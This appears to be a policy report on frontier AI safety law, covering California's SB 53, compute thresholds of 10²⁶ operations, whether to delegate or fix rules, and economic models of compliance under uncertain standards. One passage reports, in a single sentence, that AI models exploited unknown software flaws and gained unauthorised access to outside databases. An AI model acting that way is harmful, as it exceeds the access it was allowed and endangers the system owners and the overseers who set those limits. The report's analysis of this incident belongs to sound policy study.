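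GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who delay may leave the public exposed. An open-ended duty can address both problems because the law can take effect now and its content can improve later. SB 53 takes this approach by letting developers design their own safeguards while requiring them to publish evidence that officials and outsiders can learn from.

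Schuett and colleagues made the fullest argument for this approach in 2024, recommending starting with principles and adding detail later. Principles cost more to enforce, but detailed rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Most of the seven assumptions behind their argument still hold.

| Assumption in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Frontier risks are poorly understood and change quickly | They still change quickly, but incidents have made some of them much clearer |
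| Many safety practices are new | Holds |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Holds, partly because they alone have full access to their strongest models |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Holds |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Holds: the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began |
| Regulators are better at judging company practices than at writing detailed rules | Largely untested in the US, where state officials have little power to judge a safety framework |
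| Frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | Plausible for the largest companies, doubtful for smaller ones |

The assumption about poorly understood risks has weakened most. GovAI notes that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, both hypothetical dangers when SB 53 passed. California's government has responded much as Schuett and colleagues would have expected. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations under which the state would set baseline safety requirements, which each company now sets for itself. Independent testers would check models during training, development and use, and the state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

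These are only recommendations, and they show a drawback of how SB 53 delegates. No agency can tighten the developers' frameworks, so California has to pass new legislation to move from principles to rules. Schuett and colleagues had recommended close supervision and more regulatory expertise alongside the principles, but California adopted the principles first and is now trying to add the supervision.

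The claim that developers know best rests partly on their access to unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many capability tests. The company's best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, and its strongest unreleased model scored 186.3. A regulator who tests only public models would miss that difference. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, which could in time make regulators less dependent on what developers tell them.

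The assumption about regulatory uncertainty was reasonable for the few very large companies at the frontier in 2024, because they have lawyers who can follow several laws at once. But if strong models need less and less computation, smaller companies may reach the frontier too. Few South Korean start-ups had a compliance plan weeks before the AI Basic Act took effect, which suggests that smaller companies would cope less well.

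### How the thresholds entered the law

Training a model involves an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which engineers count as operations. In general, the more operations a developer uses, the more the model can do. A company can estimate the count before training starts, but it can't estimate the model's abilities that early. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* adds that the count is more closely related to performance than other simple measures, such as the size of the training data, and is hard to manipulate.

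President Biden's 2023 executive order set an interim reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The most capable models at the time had used 5 × 10²⁵ or fewer, so the reporting duty would begin only when a developer at least doubled the largest known training run. The order set a far lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Its drafters evidently understood that the same amount of computation can be more dangerous in one kind of model than in another.

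The Commerce Department never finished the definition meant to replace the stopgap. It proposed a regulation in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the regulation was final. SB 1047 had already used the stopgap figure by then, and SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois law and South Korea's decree later adopted it.

In December 2023, EU lawmakers set their training-compute threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations to cover the leading models that already existed. The Commission said at the time that these included OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Models above the threshold are presumed to be subject to the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models. The American threshold was instead a guess about where unfamiliar dangers would start.

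### What the 2026 models mean for coverage

Kaplan said that public estimates of Anthropic's training runs had typically been too high. A colleague clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning, the stage after initial training in which a model learns from rewards, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Otherwise, a company could have stayed under 10²⁶ by leaving out a stage that uses a lot of compute. The low figures also differ from what Anthropic expected. The company had told a writer quoted by Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model, but that future models would be much bigger.

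The effect on coverage depends on whether a model counts as a frontier model and whether a company counts as a frontier developer, since the American state laws define both terms. One frontier model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. The definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications in a model's compute total. The examples below are invented.

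| Case | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A 7 × 10²⁵ model from a company that also has a model above 10²⁶ | The company is a frontier developer, but this is not a frontier model | Presumption applies |
| The same model from a company with nothing larger | Neither the company nor the model | Presumption applies |
| The same model after another 4 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning | Both, since the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Presumption applies |
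| An 8 × 10²⁴ model | Neither, unless the company has a larger model | Only if the Commission designates it |

Anthropic is probably a frontier developer. Kaplan wrote only about "most" of the year's models, and a commenter on backslashN's post points out that the largest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. But California's main duties apply to frontier models. A large developer's safety framework must cover its frontier models, it must publish a transparency report before releasing one, and the critical safety incidents it must report involve them. A frontier developer under SB 53 could therefore release a state-of-the-art model below the threshold with no transparency report. Many developers would probably publish one anyway, because using a single procedure for every model is simpler and customers expect a report.

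A company that has never used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run has no duties under these laws, however capable its models are. Kaplan considers it realistic that a developer could stay at the frontier in future without crossing that threshold, even if it put no limits on its own research.

California's definition also doesn't mention the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material that one model writes for another. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts this computation if it happens before release. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to generate synthetic data with a large model and 4 × 10²⁵ to train a smaller model on it. The EU total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. California's could be 1.2 × 10²⁶ or 4 × 10²⁵, depending on whether a court treats generating the data as part of training.

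### Who may change the number

In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, and the Department of Technology advises it each year. The department must consider whether companies can tell early on that a definition covers them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. All three criteria favour counting operations, but Kaplan's disclosure weakens the case on the third, because outsiders' estimates of Anthropic's totals had been wrong. The disclosure came six months after the department stopped taking public comments and four weeks before its first report is due.

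The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed, would have been more flexible because an agency would have updated its computing threshold every year. But the final bill also required a model to have cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not have changed that figure. If computing became half as expensive, a developer could have bought twice as many operations before the law applied. An earlier version covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That version would have covered the Claude models that now fall below the threshold, but developers and officials would have had to agree on how to measure performance.

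The European Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold as algorithms or hardware improve. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, based on seven criteria, including benchmark results and number of users. This power covers the last case in the table, though the Commission must first learn that the model exists and is dangerous.

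Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could only raise the coverage thresholds. The drafters had a respectable reason for this, since ordinary companies can afford larger training runs as computing gets cheaper, and a fixed threshold could end up covering thousands of harmless models. In the 1990s, commercial machines kept exceeding the legal definition of a supercomputer in American export controls, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Smaller companies also have the assurance that no official can suddenly bring them under the law by lowering the thresholds.

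But better algorithms push dangerous models below the threshold. The same LessWrong commenter guesses that Fable 5, a leading Claude model from June 2026, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that new methods have since cut the requirement threefold. If so, a developer could now build an equivalent with about 10²⁶, the states' threshold, and a further threefold improvement would reduce that to about 3 × 10²⁵. An official who could only raise the threshold could do nothing about this except ask Congress for help. States might not be able to fill the gap either, because the bill would restrict their power to add their own duties.

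Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would burden smaller developers and help rich laboratories. Sacks put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed figure. Four days later, Kaplan's article showed that this estimate was far too high for most of one leading laboratory's models. The worry about small companies is fair, but a revenue test can address it, and the state laws already require safety frameworks only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

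### When obeying the rule doesn't help

Researchers at the Institute for Law and AI call this kind of failure "governance misspecification", a term adapted from AI research, where a system trained on a bad measure of success learns the wrong behaviour. Rules often use something easy to measure as a proxy for what lawmakers care about. If the proxy stops tracking that goal, the rule fails even when everyone obeys it. This can happen at two steps with compute thresholds, because lawmakers who want to reduce catastrophic risk use a model's abilities as a proxy for the risk and the number of computing operations as a proxy for the abilities.

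Better enforcement could have helped with Volkswagen, which cheated on its emissions tests, but inspecting a company that trains an excellent model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations more often would only confirm that it has done nothing wrong.

A limit based on a different number might fail in the same way. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objected that the measure ignores reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 had a higher loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Kaplan also expects developers to respond to such a limit by doing more reinforcement learning,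 which may produce worse-behaved models. Kaplan would combine loss with capability scores and other measures, but capability scores are available only once the model exists.

Defenders of the 10²⁶ threshold can reply that it was meant only as a filter to spare thousands of companies from hiring lawyers, and that a covered company must still assess what its models can do. This is a good argument for having a threshold but a weaker one for fixing the number in a statute. The filter is useful only while it covers the dangerous models, and changing a statutory number takes a new bill.

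Agencies also write tests that are poor proxies for what they want to regulate. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of AI chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data above a certain speed. Nvidia complied by selling China a version of its chips with slower connections. A year later the department replaced the connection-speed test with a different one.

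### Agencies are slow too

The usual argument for delegation is that agencies can correct mistakes faster than legislatures can. The record is mixed.

| Change | Who made it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Omnibus, postponing the EU's high-risk duties | EU legislature | 8 months from proposal to entry into force |
| Rewriting of the RAISE Act | New York legislature | 9 months from the original vote |
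| New tests for AI chip exports | US Commerce Department | 12 months from the first version |
| Reporting regulation under the 2023 executive order | US Commerce Department | Unfinished after almost 15 months |
| First harmonised standard under the AI Act | European standards bodies and the Commission | 3 years and 5 months from the request |
| Workplace safety regulations, 1981–2010 | US Labor Department | More than 7 years on average |
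| First major overhaul of the Toxic Substances Control Act | US Congress | 40 years |

The average for workplace safety comes from a 2012 review by the US Government Accountability Office. The periods are not strictly comparable, because Congress was not working on the chemicals law for all of those 40 years. Still, legislatures in New York and Brussels moved about as fast as the quickest agency in the table. Each had a deadline to meet or a governor's signature to secure, and both were removing or postponing duties, which the industry supported. A vote to tighten a threshold might take much longer.

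The chip regulation took effect quickly partly because the department issued it without first collecting comments and waived the usual 30-day wait. An ordinary federal regulation goes through public comment, often several months of White House review, and then at least 30 to 60 days before it applies. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the process at anywhere from several months to several years. Anthropic released five notable models between April and November 2026, so a regulation that took a year could easily be several models behind by the time it came out. Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline or limiting the comment period in the statute.

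An agency can also use its power to make a law weaker. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, every change to the coverage thresholds would take companies out of the law. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. By contrast, anyone who wants to raise California's threshold has to pass a bill and defend the change in public. A fixed threshold can therefore protect a safety law from hostile officials even while better algorithms make the threshold less useful. Federal choices can still affect California's law, though, because the state's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any federal definition where that fits the law's purposes.

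### The case for waiting

The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group usually sceptical of regulation, argues that lawmakers should wait rather than specify the rules now or delegate them. The case for waiting, like the case for delegation, starts from ignorance about which safeguards work. If nobody knows, an agency doesn't either, and companies will spend money satisfying its guesses. Meanwhile, the ordinary law on negligence, fraud and defective products still applies. Lawmakers who wait can target harms that have actually occurred, and a narrow rule written later may need less amendment than a broad one written early.

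Suppose, using invented numbers, that a premature rule would waste $200 million a year and a serious accident would cost $100 billion. If the rule cut the yearly chance of that accident by 0.1 percentage points, it would save an expected $100 million a year, so waiting would be cheaper. If it cut the chance by 0.5 points, it would save an expected $500 million a year, and waiting would be a mistake. Both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about waiting, because the answer depends on how well a rule written today would work. The case for waiting is weaker when the harm is irreversible, since lawmakers can repeal a wasteful rule but can't undo a mass poisoning. The case also depends on lawmakers being able to act quickly once the evidence arrives.

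Waiting to legislate still delegates to the courts, which must decide after an accident how careful the developer should have been. SB 53's reporting duties may therefore suit people who favour waiting better than no law would, since they cost large companies little and produce the evidence lawmakers would be waiting for. But companies have to report only on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so lawmakers could wait for years without hearing about the models that matter most.

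## What does theory predict when a safety duty is unclear?

Economic theory predicts that companies will do more than the law requires when a duty is slightly unclear, and may do much less when it is very unclear. It also predicts that they will delay spending that would pay off under only one version of a coming regulation. These predictions come from models in which companies weigh the cost of compliance against expected fines. The models can help identify which facts would affect compliance, but they cannot show how AI developers actually behave.

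### How often the same question comes up

Kaplow also compared the costs of settling a law's content before and after people act. An agency that settles it in advance pays once. If a court settles it afterwards, every company has to pay advisers to predict the answer, and the court then has to work it out too. A precise rule therefore costs more to write but less to apply, so it is the better choice when the same situation comes up often. Companies are also more likely to follow a law whose content they can look up cheaply.

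Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precise rule on testing AI models costs $10 million to write and $20,000 to apply to each release. An open-ended duty costs almost nothing to write but $200,000 to apply to each release. The precise rule saves $180,000 per release, so it pays for itself after 56 releases. Five developers that each release six models a year would make that many releases in less than two years, so a precise rule can be worth its cost even when there are only a handful of developers.

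New kinds of risk are a bigger obstacle to a precise rule. If the agency has to rewrite the rule every year at full cost, the precise rule costs $10.6 million a year and the open-ended duty costs $6 million. A reporting deadline would rarely need rewriting, so this comparison fits Schuett and colleagues' advice to specify reporting duties but keep testing duties abstract.

The arithmetic leaves out what the regulator can learn by waiting. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider a regulator that does not know how much a precaution costs the companies it regulates. Under an open-ended duty, the regulator can infer companies' costs from what they do, then decide what the duty requires. This works best with many small companies, because none can influence the outcome alone. A large company has a reason to do little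 at first so that the regulator will require less of it later.

Suppose a safeguard is worth $10 million to the public and costs a developer $6 million to build in from the start, but $13 million to add to a finished model. A regulator that demands the safeguard in advance produces a net gain of $4 million. If the regulator waits until the model is finished without it, adding the safeguard costs more than it is worth. A developer that expects this will leave the safeguard out. Frontier AI has a few large companies and expensive training runs, so it is close to this case. But Kotowski and colleagues also find that the information gained by waiting can be worth having despite such manoeuvres, especially when the regulator is very unsure what to require.

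### Aiming for a line that nobody can see

Kaplow's argument mostly concerns the total cost of a legal system. Another line of research asks how much care one company will take if it does not know where a court or regulator will draw the line. In the simplest version, the company chooses the level of effort that minimises

cost of effort + penalty × chance of falling short

Suppose each unit of safety effort costs $1 million, the penalty for falling short is a fixed $8 million, and the company expects the law to require 5 units on average. Every level within the range is equally likely.

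| Required level | What the company spends | Its expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 4 to 6 | $6 million | $6 million |
| 3 to 7 | $7 million | $7 million |
| 2 to 8 | $8 million or nothing | $8 million |
| 1 to 9 | Nothing | $8 million |

When the range is 4 to 6, the sixth unit of effort costs $1 million and cuts the chance of falling short from one half to zero. That saves an expected $4 million, so the company makes the effort. As the range widens, each unit of effort reduces the chance of a fine by less, and eliminating that chance costs more. At 2 to 8, meeting the strictest possible reading costs exactly as much as the fine. At 1 to 9, it costs more than the fine, and a company that stops halfway, at $5 million, still has an even chance of paying $8 million, so it does better to spend nothing and accept the fine.

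The average requirement is 5 in every row, so the company's behaviour changes only because of the spread. The sudden drop comes partly from assuming that all levels in the range are equally likely. If the possible requirements follow a bell curve around 5, the company spends about $6.5 million at a standard deviation of 1 and $6.8 million at 1.5, and it still gives up at 2.

The economists John Calfee and Richard Craswell worked out the general form of this problem in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. Their example is a railway whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields. The railway chooses a level of risk, x, without knowing what level a court will allow. L(x) is the expected harm, and F(x) is the chance that the court will find the risk too high. If the railway must pay for all the harm when the court finds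 the risk too high, its expected bill is F(x) × L(x).

Two forces push the railway away from the best level of risk for society, x*. It may escape liability, so it ignores part of the harm and takes too little care. But extra care also makes it less likely to be liable for anything, which encourages too much care. The railway will do too little if the following expression is positive and too much if it is negative:

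[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

The prime (′) denotes how fast the harm, or the chance of liability, rises as the railway takes more risk. The first term measures the incentive to do too little, and the second measures the incentive to do too much.

The working paper does not calculate what happens as the range of possible requirements widens. *Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998), a survey of this research, concludes that companies will generally take too much care unless decision-makers' views vary greatly. Similarly, *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) credits *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) with showing that uncertainty can lead to overcompliance, but that high uncertainty can weaken incentives and lead to undercompliance.

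Courts that are too strict as often as they are too lenient can still cause overcompliance or undercompliance, because the two kinds of mistake do not cancel out. Calfee and Craswell find that undercompliance is most likely when the best level of risk is close to zero. This is worrying for catastrophic AI risk, where many people would put the acceptable level very low.

### How the penalty works

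Companies overcomply mainly because they fear a large penalty for a small mistake. If the penalty starts at zero and rises with the seriousness of the violation, this incentive to overcomply (Calfee and Craswell's second force) disappears, and uncertainty can only lead companies to do too little. State AI laws set maximum fines, so a court could impose a small fine for a small lapse. The FRONTIER Act's fines of up to $1 million a day also start low for a developer that corrects a lapse quickly. Both designs therefore weaken the incentive to overcomply.

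Liability for accidents can work the same way. Schwartz describes an example from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan, in which the owner of a cricket ground must build a fence to protect passers-by. Suppose the best height is 10 feet, but every court wrongly insists on 11. If the owner pays only for injuries that an 11-foot fence would have prevented, the extra foot costs more than the injuries it would prevent, so the owner still builds to 10 feet. If the owner must pay for every injury, including those from balls that would have cleared either fence, building to 11 feet may be cheaper.

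Courts can tell fairly easily whether a ball would have cleared a fence, but they might find it very hard to decide whether another month of testing would have prevented the harm from an attack by someone who used an AI model. Schwartz suspects that courts often ignore this question when it is difficult and make the defendant pay for all the harm. If courts did the same with AI, developers would have a stronger reason to overcomply.

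Weak enforcement makes companies give up sooner. In the example above, suppose the authority catches only three out of four violators, so the expected penalty falls from $8 million to $6 million. The company still spends $5 million when the requirement is certain. When the requirement could fall anywhere from $4 million to $6 million, the company is indifferent between meeting the strictest reading and giving up, and with any wider range it gives up. Raising the fine has the opposite effect. At $20 million, the company would meet the strictest reading even if the range were $1 million to $9 million. Calfee and Craswell warn against simply multiplying fines to make up for weak enforcement, since this can turn too little care into too much. They also show that companies that dislike risk have a stronger incentive to overcomply.

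If the company can only comply or not, Schwartz reports that court mistakes in either direction reduce compliance instead. Suppose compliance costs $5 million, the fine is $8 million, and courts wrongly fine 20% of compliant companies and let off 30% of the others. Complying reduces the chance of a fine from 70% to 20%, which saves an expected $4 million. This is less than the cost of complying, so the company does not comply. A duty to publish a safety framework is roughly a yes-or-no choice, while a duty to test "adequately" is a matter of degree. The same uncertainty could therefore discourage developers from publishing but make them test too much.

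Companies can dislike uncertainty even when it hardly affects how much safety work they do. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, study a company that has already chosen its best level of effort. More uncertainty raises its chance of a penalty, and slightly adjusting its effort recovers very little of the loss. They therefore expect large companies to accept stricter rules in exchange for clarity. According to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), more uncertainty harms companies this way when authorities pursue the worst violations first. So a developer's complaint about a vague law may be sincere even if the law has not made its models less safe.

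*Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, departs from this framework and predicts that less uncertainty tends to increase compliance. It also argues that paid legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, and that a regulator can respond by clarifying the law or reminding companies that it is still unclear.

Schwartz noted in 1998 that there was almost no evidence on how often courts make such mistakes or how the mistakes affect behaviour. The next section covers studies of other industries that provide some of this evidence.

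### Why a company might wait

These models assume the company must act now. If a regulator will soon clarify the duty, the company can also wait, which is valuable when it cannot undo a purchase.

Suppose a safety measure costs $100 million. It will be worth $160 million to the company if the coming regulation requires it and $40 million if not, and the chances are even. If the company buys now, the measure is worth $100 million on average, so the expected gain is zero. If it waits a year, it buys only if the regulation requires the measure, and gains $60 million. At a discount rate of 10%, that gain is worth about $55 million today, and an even chance of it is worth about $27 million. The company should therefore wait unless it is more than about 92% sure that the regulation will require the measure.

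A second measure also costs $100 million but is worth $130 million whatever the regulation requires. Buying it now gains $30 million. Buying it in a year gains $30 million then, which is worth about $27 million today, so the company should buy it now.

Uncertainty therefore delays spending tailored to one possible regulation much more than spending that is useful under all of them. Protecting model weights from theft is probably useful under all of them, because a developer wants to keep its weights from competitors whatever the law says. Software that produces reports in one agency's format is tailored to one regulation. A laboratory built for a prescribed test might be either, depending on whether the developer could use it for other tests.

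In both examples, the company loses only time by waiting the year. If going without the first measure carried an expected fine of more than about $27 million that year, the company would do better to buy it at once. A duty already in force therefore discourages waiting if companies expect somebody to enforce it. A promise not to fine anyone for a year, like South Korea's, removes much of that pressure. If the measure would have prevented an accident during the year, most of the harm from waiting could fall on people outside the company, and the company's calculation would include only the part it expected to pay for.

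### When vagueness might help

Some economists argue that uncertainty can improve a law. Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, considers an authority that sets a threshold but measures imperfectly where each company stands. A European competition rule, for example, exempts certain agreements if the companies' market shares are below 30%. Officials might measure a 25% share as 31%, or a 35% share as 29%, so companies on either side of the threshold cannot be sure whether they will be exempt.

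Suppose an AI law banned models with a risk score above 30 and set the fine at $60 million. One model scores 28 and would earn its developer $5 million. Another scores 32 and would earn $50 million. If officials measured risk perfectly, the developers would release the first model and not the second. Now suppose officials would judge the first model to be above the limit 30% of the time and the second 70% of the time. The expected fines are $18 million and $42 million, so the developers drop the $5 million model and release the $50 million one. The public accepts slightly more risk in return for ten times the benefit.

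Lang's result assumes that the authority has put the line in the right place and that benefits to companies should count. Neither assumption is safe for catastrophic AI risk. Nobody knows where the line should be, and the uncertainty in Lang's theory would allow the most profitable of the AI models just above it. If harm rises steeply beyond the line, the harm from one such model could far exceed the profits from all the others.

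Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci give a different reason to value uncertainty, which is that care costs some companies more than others. When the standard is clear, companies with very different costs tend to do exactly what it requires. Uncertainty leads companies that can take care cheaply to do more and the others to do less. Companies also guess what is "reasonable" partly from their own circumstances, so one that finds precautions cheap will assume that they are cheap for others too and that the law requires a lot. This could lead a wealthy AI laboratory to test more than a small competitor under the same rules. But a company that finds safety expensive could just as sincerely conclude that the law requires very little, even if its models are the most dangerous.

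Uncertainty can also make cheating harder. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci cite research showing that people find it harder to game a reward scheme when they do not know how much each measure counts. If a law names six tests, a developer can train its model to pass those six. If an independent verifier chooses from a larger set that the developer has not seen, the developer has more reason to make the model safer in general. A law can provide this benefit without a vague duty by stating clearly what a model must not do and keeping only the test questions secret, as schools do with exams.

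Lang also mentions earlier work in which uncertainty about how often an insurer checks claims might deter fraud. This uncertainty does not deter companies that treat unknown odds like known ones. Large developers with risk departments may be closer to that group than people filing insurance claims are.

### Models of AI regulation

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that share the work of making a product. One builds a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both, and the companies then decide how much to invest.

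A simplified version with invented numbers shows how regulation can backfire. The product earns $4 million for each unit of safety, and the two companies split the revenue equally. Each company pays for the safety it adds, and its cost in millions of dollars is the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each company adds one unit. The product's safety level is then 2, and each company makes a profit of $3 million.

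Now suppose the regulator requires only the adapting company to ensure that the product reaches a safety level of at least 1.9. The model builder then adds no safety and leaves the adapter to reach 1.9 alone. The builder makes $3.8 million and the adapter makes about $0.2 million, just enough to stay in business. The final product is less safe than it was without the law. If the regulator instead requires the builder to reach 1.1 and the finished product to reach 2.2, safety rises and each company makes about $3.2 million. Both are better off than without the law because it also commits the other company to doing its share.

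The "weak" regulation in Laufer and colleagues' title is a low requirement, not a vague one. In their model, the regulator announces the exact level before anyone invests, and the penalties are strict. The model therefore has little bearing on open-ended duties, though it does show that lawmakers should be careful about which company they regulate. Its central warning is about regulating only the companies that adapt an AI model, whereas most of the frontier laws covered earlier regulate the company that builds it.

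*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does not find the backfiring effect. Tsoy models one AI provider and several competing companies that use its system, and estimates the benefit of safety training from research on how errors fall as training data grows. In this model, minimum safety levels increase investment in safety whether they apply to the provider or to the companies, although strict ones cut profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference in results to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The backfiring effect may therefore depend on market conditions rather than hold generally.

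Tsoy also represents regulation as a known minimum safety level, and the model covers everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, rather than catastrophes. A model of open-ended duties would need a range of possible minimums instead, which the earlier examples suggest could matter a great deal. A company that is unsure whether the minimum is 1.9 or 3 might aim for 3, aim for 1.9 and risk falling short, or leave the market.

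### What would settle it for AI developers

The theory turns on four quantities, and none of them is well known for frontier developers.

Researchers could measure the spread of plausible readings fairly cheaply by asking ten lawyers, separately, to estimate the cost of the cheapest safety programme they would be willing to defend in court. If the estimates were close together, the models would predict mild overcompliance, but if they ranged from almost nothing to more than the fine, the models would predict that some companies would give up on complying. The spread probably varies from law to law. The lawyers might largely agree about SB 53, since developers choose most of the content of their own frameworks, but they would probably disagree much more about the FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk test.

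The size of fines is easier to find. Under the EU's duties for general-purpose models, a company with €10 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million. A one-in-ten chance of paying that would justify spending €30 million on compliance. In New York, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so the same odds would justify spending only $100,000. Fines alone would therefore give a large developer little reason to overcomply in New York, however vague the law was. Lawsuits, lost customers and embarrassment could matter more, but including them in the models would require figures for each.

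Developers largely have to guess how likely enforcement is, because the laws are new and the offices that enforce them are small. The likelihood may also vary between developers. If officials investigate mainly after serious incidents, a developer that has never had one may reasonably expect not to be investigated, and may prepare less than one would expect from the size of the fine.

The last quantity is the share of safety work that is useful under only one regulation. If it is 10%, an unclear law can delay only a small part of a developer's safety programme, but if it is 60%, most of the programme could be waiting for an agency to decide. Developers' budgets would show this share, but spending is not among the ten topics that the state laws require safety frameworks to cover.

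## What have unclear rules done to investment and compliance in other industries?

Studies of power plants, wind farms and medical devices give good support to one of the theory's predictions, that companies delay buying expensive equipment they cannot resell while a rule is in doubt. Research spending, however, often rises. Fewer studies cover compliance, but they suggest that a short list of broad duties can work better than a long list of detailed ones if officials visit companies and discuss what the duties mean.

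### Three kinds of uncertainty

A company may not know what a rule will say, whether the rule will survive, or how officials will enforce it. Economists often group these uncertainties under one label, but they can occur separately. Makers of high-risk AI in Europe spent two years without knowing what Article 9 would mean in practice. Developers in New York can read most of their duties in the RAISE Act, but Congress may displace it soon after it takes effect. South Korean companies do not know how strict the ministry will be once its promise not to impose fines runs out.

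Delegation always leaves companies unsure what a rule will say until the agency, standards body or court has finished its work. It also makes a rule less certain to last, because a court can void a regulation that goes beyond the statute, though a legislature can also repeal a detailed statute. Uncertainty about enforcement depends mostly on budgets and political will rather than on delegation. Duties such as "reasonable care" are the exception, because the officials who choose which companies to pursue also influence what the duty comes to mean.

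Several of the best-known investment studies concern survival. That makes them weaker evidence against delegation than they first appear.

### Power plants waiting for a court

In May 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which would tighten pollution limits for power plants in 28 eastern states from 2010. Coal plants already had to hold a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and under the new rule they would need two per ton. Permits issued before 2010 would still cover a full ton, so plants had a financial reason to cut pollution early and save the spare permits. A plant could burn low-sulphur coal or install a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur from exhaust gas. Scrubbers cost a lot to install and little to run, and the owner can't recover the installation cost if the rule disappears.

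Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the region the rule covered, sued to be left out. Their plants had a real chance of being exempted until December 2008, when a federal appeals court excused Minnesota but not the other two. *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey 2017) compared 81 coal units in these three states with 880 in the other covered states and 200 in states the rule never covered.

Among units that had no scrubber in 2004, those in Florida, Minnesota and Texas were about 12 percentage points less likely to install one by 2009 than units in the other covered states. Their emission rates fell no more than those of plants the rule didn't cover. Their owners seem to have bought cleaner coal instead, which they could stop buying at any time, although this result is statistically weaker. In 2010, units in Florida and Texas became more likely than others to install scrubbers, which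 fits the one to two years that installation usually takes. None of the nine Minnesota units still without a scrubber installed one.

The published version of *Waiting for the Courts* (2019) found that plants less likely to face the rule reduced pollution by 13% less on average, and that the delay added $124 million to compliance costs. The working paper had estimated this added cost at $252 million, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

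The three states chose to sue, and their plants may have differed from the rest in ways that affected the results. In 2004, for example, those plants emitted about half as much sulphur dioxide per unit of heat. To account for this, Dorsey matched similar units and looked only at companies that ran plants both in the three states and elsewhere, and the estimated difference remained. The plants had also responded much like others to an earlier acid rain programme. When Dorsey kept only states with similar politics, the estimate was about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

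A harder problem is that the lawsuit made the rule less likely to apply as well as less certain. A plant with an even chance of escaping the rule has reason to spend less, even if its owners do not mind uncertainty. The study is therefore good evidence about companies that might escape a rule, but weaker evidence about companies that will certainly face one and do not know what it will say, which is the usual position under a delegated AI law.

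Waiting was not obviously a mistake either. The court also accepted some of the objections to the rule as a whole, and the agency eventually replaced it with one that did not use the old permits. This contributed to a collapse in permit prices, so any company that had cut pollution early to save permits would have seen them lose most of their value.

### Renewable energy and governments that change their minds

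From the late 1990s, many US states required electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, studied how much companies then invested in wind farms and other renewable plants. According to Dorsey's summary, the requirements raised investment on average, but raised it significantly less in states with a history of reversing their regulations.

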